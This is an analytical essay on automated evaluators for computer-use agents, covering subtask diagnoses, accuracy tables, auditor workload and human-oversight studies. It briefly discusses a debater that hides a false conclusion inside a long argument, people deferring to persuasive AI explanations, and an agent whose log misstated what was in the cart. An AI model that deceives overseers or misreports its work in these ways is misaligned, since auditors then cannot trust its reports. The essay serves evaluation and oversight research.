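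Another solution is to have a model look for gaps before the evaluator gives a verdict. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that provides rewards for training agents. One model selects milestones from the run, and another checks each of them using only the action and the screens before and after it. A reviewer then examines the list for missing milestones, lenient criteria and weak evidence. For example, it may report that the list has no check that the final state was saved. The other models revise and recheck the milestones until the reviewer accepts them or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

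The final judge in OS-Themis considers the instruction, the run and the history of revisions, rather than just adding up the milestones, and is more cautious if the milestones needed several corrections. It has more information than the last stage of *GUIDE*, which has to rely on what earlier calls wrote. On 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and websites, OS-Themis was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than an evaluator that looks only at the last two screens. This comparison covers the whole design, so it does not show how much the reviewer or the judge contributed.

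*StructAgent* also ends with an auditor, which has a different role from the milestone checker. The auditor must first work out what the task requires, then compare this with the evidence, list any gaps and give a single verdict.

A model that combines diagnoses is more flexible than a rule, but its decision is harder to check. Under the strict rule, anyone can recompute the final verdict from the subtask verdicts. When *GUIDE* passes a run with a failed subtask, the final model treats the failure as unimportant and adds a brief justification, which an auditor also has to check.

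### How accurate is *GUIDE*?

On the e-commerce runs, *GUIDE* gave the same verdict as people in 95.80% of cases, compared with 90.45% for WebJudge, which selects relevant screenshots and judges them together. *GUIDE* made 39 mistakes and WebJudge made 89. Most of the difference comes from failed runs that the evaluators judged successful, 17 for *GUIDE* and 60 for WebJudge. The two were closer on successful runs, where *GUIDE* judged 22 to be failures and WebJudge 29.

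According to Zhai and colleagues, *GUIDE*'s mistakes most often came from missing business knowledge, such as what counts as a finished order on the platform. Dividing the run into smaller parts cannot supply that knowledge. They suggest adding a short description of the platform's conventions to the prompt.

The table shows accuracy by run length. Zhai and colleagues report the percentages; the group sizes are the ones that fit those percentages and add up to 932.

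| Steps in the run | Runs (inferred) | *GUIDE* | WebJudge | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 338 | 97.6% | 92.9% | 4.7 |
| 10–20 | 254 | 94.9% | 92.5% | 2.4 |
| 20–30 | 145 | 93.8% | 89.0% | 4.8 |
| 30–40 | 76 | 96.1% | 89.5% | 6.6 |
| 40–50 | 75 | 95.9% | 85.3% | 10.6 |
| 50–80 | 44 | 93.2% | 75.0% | 18.2 |

Zhai and colleagues write that the lead "grows monotonically" as runs get longer, but it falls from 4.7 to 2.4 points between the first two groups. It grows after that, and the general pattern supports their claim that shorter inputs help most with long runs.

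The largest lead is also the least certain, because it comes from only about 44 runs. *GUIDE* judged 41 of them correctly and WebJudge 33. That difference is probably more than luck, but the true lead could easily be as small as 7 percentage points or as large as 30.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this group of long runs because only 18.2% of them, about eight, succeeded. An evaluator that marked every run as a failure would be right 81.8% of the time, which is better than WebJudge. *GUIDE* beats this trivial evaluator by about five runs, but its accuracy does not show how many of the successful runs it recognised.

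Of the 50 additional runs that *GUIDE* judged correctly, 16 had fewer than ten steps. Zhai and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to avoiding the overload that long inputs cause, but a run of seven or eight screens should not overload a modern model. Something else must help on short runs, and the experiments in which they removed parts of the system suggest what it might be.

| Version | Accuracy | Successful runs wrongly failed (of 345) | Failed runs wrongly passed (of 587) |
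|---|---|---|---|
| Full *GUIDE* | 95.80% | 22 | 17 |
| Subtask verdicts without error analysis or fixes | 93.22% | 20 | 43 |
| All-must-pass rule instead of a final model | 87.41% | 106 | 11 |
| One plain call on the whole run | 85.61% | 55 | 79 |
| Diagnosis without segmentation | 74.14% | 65 | 176 |

The run counts in the last two columns follow from the paper's reported recall and precision, where precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded.

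Removing the error analysis and fixes hardly changed how often *GUIDE* rejected a successful run, but raised the number of failed runs it accepted from 17 to 43. Having to look for problematic steps apparently makes the model less likely to accept a run that only looks complete. This could also explain part of the advantage on short runs, though Zhai and colleagues do not break down this experiment's results by run length.

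The final model passes 84 good runs that the strict rule would fail, but it also passes about six more bad ones. This tradeoff is usually good for measuring agents but may be worse for training them, because rewarding a failure teaches the agent to repeat it.

Removing segmentation causes the largest drop in accuracy, but this result exaggerates segmentation's contribution. Without segmentation, the model had to apply a prompt designed for short subtasks to the whole run, and it did much worse than a model with a plain prompt. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. A fairer comparison starts from the single call with a plain prompt, which reaches 85.61%. Segmentation with simple subtask verdicts and a final model raises accuracy by 7.6 points, and the error analysis and fixes add another 2.6. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because *GUIDE* makes several calls per run, and the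 experiments do not include a baseline that asks the plain question several times and takes the majority answer.

Results on other data are positive but weaker. On 480 phone runs, *GUIDE* reached 94.9%, against 92.6% for WebJudge with the same underlying model. A quarter of these runs were recordings of people, who hesitate, correct themselves and take detours. On those recordings, *GUIDE* reached only 85.6%, about the same as a simple evaluator that reads the actions and looks at the last screen (86.1%). On AgentRewardBench, the collection of expert-labelled web runs, its precision was 89.21%, against 82.0% for WebJudge. With the same underlying model as WebJudge, its precision was 86.67%, so somewhat more than a third of the lead comes from using a different model. Precision also doesn't measure how many successful runs an evaluator wrongly fails, and an evaluator can increase it by passing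 fewer runs.

In these experiments, Zhai and colleagues checked the quality of the segments and the final verdicts, the steps before and after the diagnosis, but did not test whether the error analyses and fixes are correct. The better verdicts are indirect evidence that the analyses contain useful information, but they do not establish that a particular analysis identifies the right cause. The 95.80% therefore applies only to *GUIDE*'s final verdict, which a single-verdict evaluator also produces. There is no accuracy figure for the error analyses and fixes, which are what make *GUIDE* attractive to a developer.

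### Local output does not require local input

Each diagnosis in *GUIDE* covers a few steps (local output), and the model receives little more than those steps when it writes the diagnosis (local input). These properties often occur together, but a developer can build an evaluator with only one of them.

Madvil and colleagues make the strongest case for local input. They used the same model, GPT-5.4, to make separate judgements inside their framework and to evaluate the whole log in a single call. They then measured what share of the places it flagged matched errors marked by human experts. On runs by a research agent, the share was 82.3% with separate judgements and 29.2% with a single call. On longer runs by a coding agent, it was 86.0% and 7.0%. The single call was far better at identifying the kinds of error in a run than at locating them. It also could not process 22.6% of the coding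 runs because they were too long.

Part of this advantage comes from the design. An evaluator that receives only one call does not have to locate the error, because the software already has a record of which call it sent. An evaluator of the whole log has to pick the right identifier out of a very long text. The measure also leaves out errors that neither version flagged. Still, a developer who wants to go straight to the faulty call benefits from the difference, whatever causes it.

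The specialised evaluators of Jia and colleagues each read the whole run, yet together they located 86% of the errors that experts had marked. This figure is a share of the expert-marked errors, whereas Madvil and colleagues report a share of the evaluator's flags, so the two cannot be compared directly. But the result shows that a model can name specific places in a run after reading all of it, at least if it has a narrow question to answer.

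The evaluator for OSWorld-Pro goes further and uses a single call. Wang and colleagues first asked separately about every pair of step and sub-goal. A run of 55 steps with nine sub-goals needs about 500 questions this way, plus any follow-ups on the pairs that match. They then asked about one step at a time and told the model which sub-goals the earlier steps had served. This cut the calls to one per step, but each call had to wait for the previous one. Since the model kept reusing the same information, they finally put all the steps and screenshots into one request.

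The answer to that request still assesses each step separately, stating which sub-goals the agent was working towards, whether they were feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed them. The best model correctly determined whether the agent had completed a sub-goal in 94.1% of cases, close to a human reviewer's 95.6%. It was much weaker at recognising infeasible sub-goals, scoring 61.9 out of 100 compared with the reviewer's 91.6. The request can contain hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes of data, and only models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family accepted it. The output consists only of labels, so an auditor can check each one against a screenshot but isn't told what caused a failure or how to fix it.

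Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, also obtain explanations from a single call. Their system, LiteTrajEval, first compresses the run so that all of it fits. Beforehand, a language model uses outputs from earlier runs to write rules for recognising suspicious ones. Ordinary software then applies these rules to each new run and marks every step as "ok", "warning" or "error". It also condenses bulky data and replaces repeated passages with references. If the run is still longer than 50,000 characters, the software shortens the outputs of "ok" steps first and keeps more of those marked "warning" or "error".

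One model call reads the compressed result and returns a report with the suspected steps, their root causes, the types of failure and several scores. The software keeps the order of the steps and the inputs to each, so the model can still connect an early mistake to a late symptom. The compression is risky because the software shortens normal-looking outputs first, and one of them may contain the decisive fact. Rules are weak evaluators for the same reason.

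Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a diagnostic system that makes several model calls per run. Both used the same model on 73 failed runs. In runs by a team of general-purpose agents, LiteTrajEval located 83.1% of the failures that people had marked to within three steps, compared with 45.4% for AgentRx. In runs by a customer-service agent, LiteTrajEval located 82.1% and AgentRx 59.2%. The whole evaluation cost $0.42 and took about half an hour with LiteTrajEval, compared with $2.46 and nearly four and a half hours with AgentRx.

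The measure favours an evaluator that names many steps, because a marked failure counts as found if any named step is close enough, and there is no penalty for the others. In the paper's example, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, and the agent cancelled the entire order. People had marked step 33 as the failure. LiteTrajEval named steps 31, 33 and 35, while AgentRx named only step 11, for an unrelated breach of policy. LiteTrajEval's explanation is clearly better here, but with a tolerance of three steps either way, three well-spaced guesses can cover 21 steps of a run. The comparison also does not measure false alarms on successful runs, since all the test runs had failed. It supports the more modest conclusion that one call on a compressed run can produce useful diagnoses at a much lower price.

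Between these extremes, an evaluator can collect evidence for each question from anywhere in the run. Rosset and colleagues score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keep the best few for each. The model that checks "the file has the new name" might then receive screenshots from steps 4 and 60. This keeps its input short without excluding earlier evidence at an arbitrary boundary. However, the evaluator has to score every combination of screenshot and criterion, and it may leave out a screenshot that contains necessary evidence if that screenshot scores too low on every criterion.

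A developer can get diagnoses for each subtask without adopting *GUIDE*'s separate calls. Separate calls make the most sense when runs are too long for one request or when the available model has trouble following long inputs. If errors often start many steps before they become visible, a call that contains the whole run, or a careful selection from it, is more likely to find the cause.

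## Why a diagnosis of one subtask is easier to check

According to Zhai and colleagues, *GUIDE* is easier to interpret because each diagnosis belongs to one subtask and has a clear scope. They did not test this claim on human auditors, but the argument behind it has four premises that can be examined separately:

1. A diagnosis refers to particular steps.
2. It includes the standard by which the evaluator judged those steps.
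3. A particular screen or tool result can refute it.
4. If two reviewers disagree, it makes clear what they disagree about.

A bare "fail" has none of these properties. If a diagnosis has all four, a person should be able to check it by reading a small part of the run. This also assumes that the relevant evidence is in that part, and that the person reads it instead of trusting the diagnosis. The premises mostly hold, but these two assumptions are less certain.

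### Testing the premises

Suppose the diagnosis of the overwritten presentation says, "At step 6 the agent pressed Ctrl+S, which saved the changes over Presentation.PPT instead of creating Presentation V2.PPT." An auditor can find the keystroke in the logged code for step 6 and look at the next screen. If it shows a "Save As" window with the new name typed in, the diagnosis is wrong. If it shows the old name in the title bar, the diagnosis is probably right, and the auditor can check the folder to be sure.

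With a bare "fail", the auditor has nowhere to start. If the task has requirements R₁ to Rₘ, the verdict means only that

¬Rⱼ for at least one j.

An auditor can confirm a verdict of failure by finding one requirement that the agent missed, but can refute it only by showing that the agent met all m requirements. A diagnosis identifies a specific requirement as missed, so the auditor doesn't have to search for one. Logicians call such an example a witness, which is often hard to find but easy to check.

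The first premise is true of failures but not always of successes. *GUIDE*'s format requires the model to list problematic steps, so a diagnosis of "success" need not point to any step. An evaluator can also point to steps without dividing the run into segments. The specialised evaluators of Jia and colleagues, for example, read the whole run and cite the span where they find a fault.

The reliability of an audit also depends on which record of a step the auditor opens. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries to go with a pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two. An auditor can make the same mistake when a diagnosis cites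 only the agent's own description of a step.

The standard in the second premise is the sub-goal. "Save the file as Presentation V2.PPT" is precise enough for most purposes, but borderline cases need further rules. The annotation guide for OSWorld-Pro, for example, specifies that rechecking something already confirmed does not count as progress, and that closing a menu after finishing a sub-goal does not count as completing the sub-goal again. *GUIDE*'s diagnoses include no such rules, so if *GUIDE* marks a misspelled title as "partial" and an auditor would mark it "fail", neither is necessarily wrong.

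A screenshot can refute a diagnosis only if the diagnosis is specific enough. "The agent pressed Ctrl+S" is either true or false of step 6. "The agent did not pay enough attention to the file name" sounds like an explanation, but it is hard to imagine a screenshot that would contradict it. *GUIDE* asks for a root cause, which encourages vague statements like this alongside specific ones. An auditor can tell them apart by asking what the screen would look like if each statement were false.

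The fourth premise has the best evidence. Wang and colleagues first asked experienced reviewers to comment on finished annotations of OSWorld-Pro runs. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. In the revised procedure, reviewers label every step themselves before they see the annotator's labels, and the software highlights the differences. If the reviewer and annotator disagree on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator has to rework the task.

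This procedure shows where people differ as well as how often. Agreement was almost perfect on which sub-goal a step served, slightly lower on whether the step completed it (κ = 0.940), and lowest on whether the step made progress (0.869) or whether the sub-goal was feasible (0.847). Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. Two reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether this is progress. If they had each given only a single verdict on the run, nobody could have seen that they disagreed about the meaning of "progress".

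### What an audit costs

Dividing a run also changes a human auditor's work. Suppose a 60-step run is divided into six segments of ten steps, and the evaluator reports the agent's one fatal error in the fourth.

| What the auditor wants to know | Steps to read with six diagnoses | Steps to read with a bare "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reported error is real | 10 | (no reported error) |
| Why the run failed | 10, if the diagnosis is right | 35 on average |
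| Whether the agent made any other error | 60 | 60 |

The figure of 35 steps applies to an auditor who reads from the beginning, recognises the error on reaching it and then stops. If the error is equally likely to be in any segment, the auditor reads 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 steps, an average of 35. An auditor who starts from the final screen and works backwards may be quicker.

In a 60-step run with six subtasks, an auditor reads about ten steps to check one diagnosis. Checking all six means reading the entire run plus the diagnoses themselves, so subtask diagnoses save effort only if the auditor is willing to leave some unchecked.

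The saving also depends on how often the agent fails. About 63% of the runs in *GUIDE*'s e-commerce data were failures. If all runs had 60 steps and the auditor read every successful run in full, the average audit would take

0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 60 = 28.5 steps

with diagnoses and about 44 steps with bare verdicts, a saving of roughly a third. If the agent failed only 10% of the time, the averages would be 55 and 57.5 steps, a saving of about 4%. So diagnoses save the most work on weak agents. As agents improve, more of the auditor's work consists of confirming successes, where diagnoses help least.

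In practice, few people read all 60 steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the summaries agents write about their own work, cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. A diagnosis may not reduce how much these developers read, but it lets them read the ten steps most likely to contain the error instead of ten they happened to open.

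For the *Counsel* dataset, professional data scientists judged errors that evaluators had already flagged. They needed about 20 minutes for each run by a customer-service agent and about 30 minutes for each run by a data-analysis agent. For the OSWorld-Pro dataset, annotators labelled every step from scratch and needed 5 to 20 hours per task, 10 to 60 times as long.

The tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Counsel*'s reviewers read conversations and code, while OSWorld-Pro's annotators studied screenshots and gave each step up to four labels. *Counsel* also cites an estimate of about two hours for annotating a run on a software-engineering benchmark, well below the OSWorld-Pro figures, so the kind of work accounts for part of the gap. The figures are consistent with the claim that checking a reported error takes less time than searching for errors, but they are not enough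 to determine how much less.

### Confirming that nothing went wrong

*Counsel*'s design shows that a diagnosis makes review easier only when the evaluator reports an error. Its reviewers received only runs in which an evaluator had flagged at least one error. For the other runs there was no claim to check, so the reviewers would have had to do the whole evaluation themselves. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to measure how many reported errors are real, but not how many errors the evaluators missed.

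Confirming that an agent made an error is easier than confirming that it made none. An auditor needs only one example to confirm that "the agent made an error at step 6", but has to read all ten steps to confirm that "the agent made no error in steps 31 to 40". Even that may not be enough if the agent changed something that no screenshot shows. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained of being able to check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

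An evaluator can narrow the gap by citing evidence for successes too. "Success: after step 7 the title bar shows Presentation V2.PPT" is much easier to check than "success", because a reader could refute it by looking at one screen. *StructAgent*'s rule for checking milestones already requires this kind of evidence.

However, this evidence covers only the requirements that someone thought of. For example, the title bar would look the same if the agent had also overwritten the original file. Visible evidence can also make people too confident. Another participant wrongly accepted an answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

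For some tasks, the auditor can avoid the problem by inspecting the result. Looking in the folder takes the same few seconds whether the run had six steps or 600, and shows both that the copy is missing and that the original was changed. But this check works equally well when the evaluator gives only a single verdict, so it isn't a reason to prefer subtask diagnoses.

### Errors that only distant steps reveal

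The ten steps of a segment may not contain the evidence an auditor needs. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in all. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. An auditor who reads only the segment where the program breaks will often see a real failure but not its cause.

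How much of a run an auditor must read depends on the type of error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which runs a separate check for each type. To find an "action mismatch", it compares an action with the reasoning step just before it, so an auditor needs to read only those two steps. For a "context miss", in which the agent overlooks something it learned earlier, the decisive information may be anywhere in the run. AgentScope keeps every suspected failure with its evidence before selecting the one that best explains the outcome, so an auditor can also examine the ones it rejected.

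One reply to the objection is that a diagnosis can cite evidence from more than one segment. When the trip-planning agent mistook the nightly price of accommodation for the price of two nights, a diagnosis could cite both the original listing and the budget line where the figure reappears. Even if 40 steps lie between them, the auditor only has to read two short passages and compare the numbers. Such a diagnosis is easy to audit because it is specific, even though its evidence is spread out.

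But the evaluator has to find the connection first. If it reports only that the budget check succeeded, an auditor who reads that segment will agree.

A harder version of this problem comes from research on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, breaking their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, in which each step looks sound. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. The judge can't distinguish the argument from a valid one by examining any single step.

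A run can have a similar structure without any dishonesty. An agent might estimate the size of a market by multiplying six quantities, one per subtask, with each estimate 20% too high. Each may be within the range a reasonable expert would accept, so six diagnoses of "success" would be defensible. But 1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99, so the final figure would be about three times the true one. This case is milder than the one Barnes and Christiano describe, since an auditor who compares all six estimates could notice that they err in the same direction, though one who checks them individually probably would not.

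Many agent tasks, unlike debates, produce a result that someone can test, which helps protect against persuasive but wrong diagnoses. For example, someone can check whether a file is in a folder, however persuasive the diagnoses are. The danger is greatest when the agent produces a research report, a forecast or a recommendation. Nobody can verify these at a glance, so people are more likely to rely on the diagnoses of the parts.

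### Experiments with people

Early studies of how people actually use a model's diagnoses were encouraging. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Teams of people and models caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. In both cases the model pointed to a specific flaw that the person could look for in the text, and a diagnosis is most helpful when it can be checked this way.

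A literature search found no experiment comparing auditors given subtask diagnoses with those given a single verdict. Studies from 2026 resemble such an experiment in different ways.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested whether structured explanations help people understand failures. Twenty participants each looked at three failed runs by a coding agent. They saw one as a raw record, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured report containing a diagram, a root cause and suggested fixes. The ten technical participants identified the root cause with 42% accuracy from the raw record, 68% with the chatbot and 89% with the report. They needed 8.4 minutes with the raw record and 3.0 with the report.

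These differences are large, but the study was small and each person saw only one failure in each format. *DiLLS* (2026) reports a similar benefit for 12 developers who used summaries at several levels of detail to diagnose teams of agents. They identified failures more confidently and comprehensively, with less effort. But unlike a developer who wants to understand a failure, an auditor has to notice when the explanation is wrong, and Joshi's experiment included no deliberately wrong explanations.

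The closest experiment to an audit is the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve new participants judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. For half of the questions, they saw the agent's ordinary record, with its screenshots and summaries. For the other half, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list marked each requirement "completed", "unknown" or "contradicted", and gave a short explanation and links to the supporting text and screenshots. This resembles a set of subtask diagnoses, except that the researchers wrote it by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick.

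Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary record to 77.1% with the list, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. The whole improvement came from the 24 correct answers, of which they wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the list.

The list may also have helped participants work faster. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it, although in such a small study this difference could be due to chance. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in the answer they should have rejected, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the list compared with 3.6 without it.

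The experiment was a hard test because the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes. An independent evaluator would catch some of those mistakes, but it will also produce some false ticks of its own, and an auditor who sees those is in the same position as these participants. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions.

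An earlier study in the same series suggests that the way a display divides the work also matters. It compared three summaries of finished runs, and participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions and 15 of 23 with a checklist of requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The result is only suggestive because the summaries covered different questions. Still, segments that follow the agent's own steps, as *GUIDE*'s do, call for caution, because a reader may judge whether the steps make sense instead of whether they led to what the user asked for.

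### When explanations make people too trusting

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of including them. Several experiments outside agent evaluation support this warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether statements were true. When the model was wrong, those who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than those who worked without help. Showing people only search results neither helped nor hurt their performance.

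The results vary. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with an AI's predicted answer. When the prediction was wrong, 47.5% of people who also saw a model-written explanation recovered from the error, compared with 27.5% of those who saw only the prediction. The explanation also made people more likely to accept correct predictions. Judging from the reported figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so accepting every prediction would have scored 60%. People who saw explanations scored 72.5%, and those who saw only the prediction scored 48.5%.

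The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check an explanation against the passage and find the gap in its reasoning, but has nothing to check an explanation of an unfamiliar fact against. If this is right, a diagnosis will help most when the relevant screen appears beside it and the reader knows the software well enough to interpret that screen. It will help least when the verdict depends on outside knowledge, such as a shop's definition of a finished order.

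The results in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. In the study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The justifications probably made little difference, since the gap is only four judgements out of 152. By contrast, language models judging without time to reason improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. A justification helps a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone, but that judge is also the least able to notice a convincing mistake.

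Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure of whether justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It corrects for a problem that any test of auditors will face. *GUIDE*'s final verdicts agree with people in 95.8% of cases, so an auditor who approves all of them without looking would also be right 95.8% of the time. To prevent this, the measure sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge assesses it correctly without the justification. It then averages the judges' accuracy with the justification over the groups:

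v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each group has equal weight, however rare it is. An auditor who approves everything scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5.

By this measure, more accurate models tended to give less useful justifications, mainly for wrong answers. In one small model, training on people's preferences between answers made the justifications of wrong answers more convincing. On wrong answers that judges had already failed to catch, their accuracy with the justification fell from 72% to 60%. The judges were language models, whose assessments agreed moderately well with the students'. Adding outside information helped, for example by comparing several attempts at the same problem or checking facts against another source, but rewriting the justifications in a different style did not. For a diagnosis of the overwritten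 presentation, the equivalent would be adding a list of the files in the folder rather than rewording the paragraph about Ctrl+S.

Making people consider the opposite answer may also help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate where the model was wrong, but had no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were false, which suggests that access to evidence is not enough if people search it for confirmation.

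An auditor can judge a segment before reading its diagnosis, as OSWorld-Pro's reviewers do with whole runs. The auditor reads the sub-goal and the ten steps, writes down a verdict and only then opens the evaluator's version. This adds little work for one segment, because the auditor has to read those steps anyway. But the auditor gives up the fastest check, which is to go straight to step 6 and look for the keystroke. That check is enough to confirm that the agent pressed Ctrl+S, but an auditor who stops there may miss what the diagnosis left out.

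## How developers use diagnoses to find patterns of failure

A diagnosis explains one failure, but a developer with hundreds of failed runs also has to decide which fault to fix first. That decision depends on how often each fault occurs and where in the agent it starts. Practitioners call this work error analysis.

### Error analysis step by step

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure that begins with reading runs and produces a list of failure types with their frequencies. A developer who already has diagnoses can follow it like this, with two further steps for the repair:

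1. Collect diagnoses from a varied set of runs. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of about 100.
2. Read a sample of the runs and write a short note on what went wrong in each. They recommend doing this for at least 30 runs before looking at a model's suggestions.
3. Group the notes and diagnoses into failure types.
4. Count the failures of each type, and keep reading until new runs reveal no new types.
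5. Trace the most common types to a component of the agent, such as its instructions, a tool or the underlying model.
6. Change that component, run the agent again and repeat the count.

Suppose an office agent fails 40 of 100 tasks. The diagnoses show that it overwrote a presentation in one run, exported a PDF instead of saving a copy in another, and gave a spreadsheet the wrong name in a third. The developer groups these as "saved the wrong file" and finds 12 such runs. In nine of them, the agent had shortened "save as Presentation V2.PPT" to "save the file" in its plan. The fault therefore lies mainly in how the agent writes plans, so the developer instructs it to copy file names into them. If the next test produces three such failures instead of 12, the repair probably worked.

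*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) advises against letting a language model invent the failure types used to group diagnoses. It recommends that a person read and annotate runs while an AI agent updates the list of types, checks earlier runs for each new pattern and selects the next runs to read. This finds types efficiently, but it can distort their apparent frequencies because the agent deliberately looks for runs that resemble known failures. A developer who wants to know how common a type is should count it in a random sample of runs.

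*How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, from the same collection of advice, recommends tracing failures to a component with a table whose rows list the last step that worked and whose columns list the first step that failed. In its example, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and executing it, and two between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. These counts show where the agent fails most often, but identifying the least reliable component also requires knowing how many runs reached each step. If 200 runs had reached the query and four had reached the calendar, the failure rates would be 6% and 50%.

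### Why the first upstream failure matters most

Both guides advise developers to record the first failure in each run, because one error can cause many others. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure in 44 unsuccessful runs by Magentic-One, a team of general-purpose agents, and found 295. About 14 of the runs contained a single failure, and the other 30 or so averaged more than nine each. If a developer counted every failure, a run in which the agent repeated one mistake nine times would weigh as much as nine runs that each ended with a single fatal error.

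*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) automatically separates causes from symptoms. The system records which earlier outputs each step uses, and a model scores each step. If a failed step depends on an earlier step that also failed, the software attributes the failure to the earlier one. Otherwise, it marks the failed step as a root cause. In 450 runs from customer service, data analysis and document processing, 63% of failed steps had inherited their failure from an earlier step.

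They also tested whether the root causes were worth repairing. In 30 failed runs, they replaced the output of the supposed root cause with a correct one and rescored the later steps. The scores improved in 26 runs. In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, though other changes during those months could have contributed. The tested workflows were also short, averaging four to six steps.

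Barke and colleagues record the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, since the agent may recover from its first error. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent overcame an early failure by switching from the web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule in LongRCA Bench and extend it to agents that instruct one another. They treat an instruction as the cause if it already contains the error and the recipient simply carries it out. With subtask diagnoses, a developer can look for the first failed subtask that no later step repairs.

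Recording only one failure per run hides any independent faults later in the run. Suppose 30 runs fail at the login page, and 20 of those would have failed at the payment page too. Repairing the login page makes only ten more runs succeed, and the number of payment failures rises by 20, as if the repair had broken the payment page. The count for a failure type is therefore the largest number of runs that a repair could fix, and the developer has to measure again to find out how many it did. Barke and colleagues keep this information by marking every failure in a run before choosing the critical one. This took them 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs.

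### What OSWorld-Pro's labels revealed

Agents with nearly the same success rate can have very different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had an evaluator label the steps of 14 agents on OSWorld-Pro. The table shows five of these agents. The three columns for actions give the percentage of steps aimed at a feasible sub-goal that advanced it.

| Agent | Tasks with all feasible sub-goals completed | Clicks | Drag-and-move | Keyboard | Steps per completed sub-goal | Steps per infeasible sub-goal |
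|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 8.7 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

A developer can't tell from Minimax M3's low success rate of 28.9% why it fails. Its keyboard actions advanced a sub-goal 78.2% of the time, but its clicks did so only 39.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5's clicks. Wang and colleagues looked at its runs and found that it often clicked in the wrong place, for example missing the "x" that closes a window. The developer would therefore start with how the model locates things on the screen, rather than how it plans.

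Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the success rate rose by one percentage point, but the share of drag-and-move actions that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. The newer model also needed about a third fewer steps per task. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 specifically on pointer actions. The labels are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because they only show that a skill improved.

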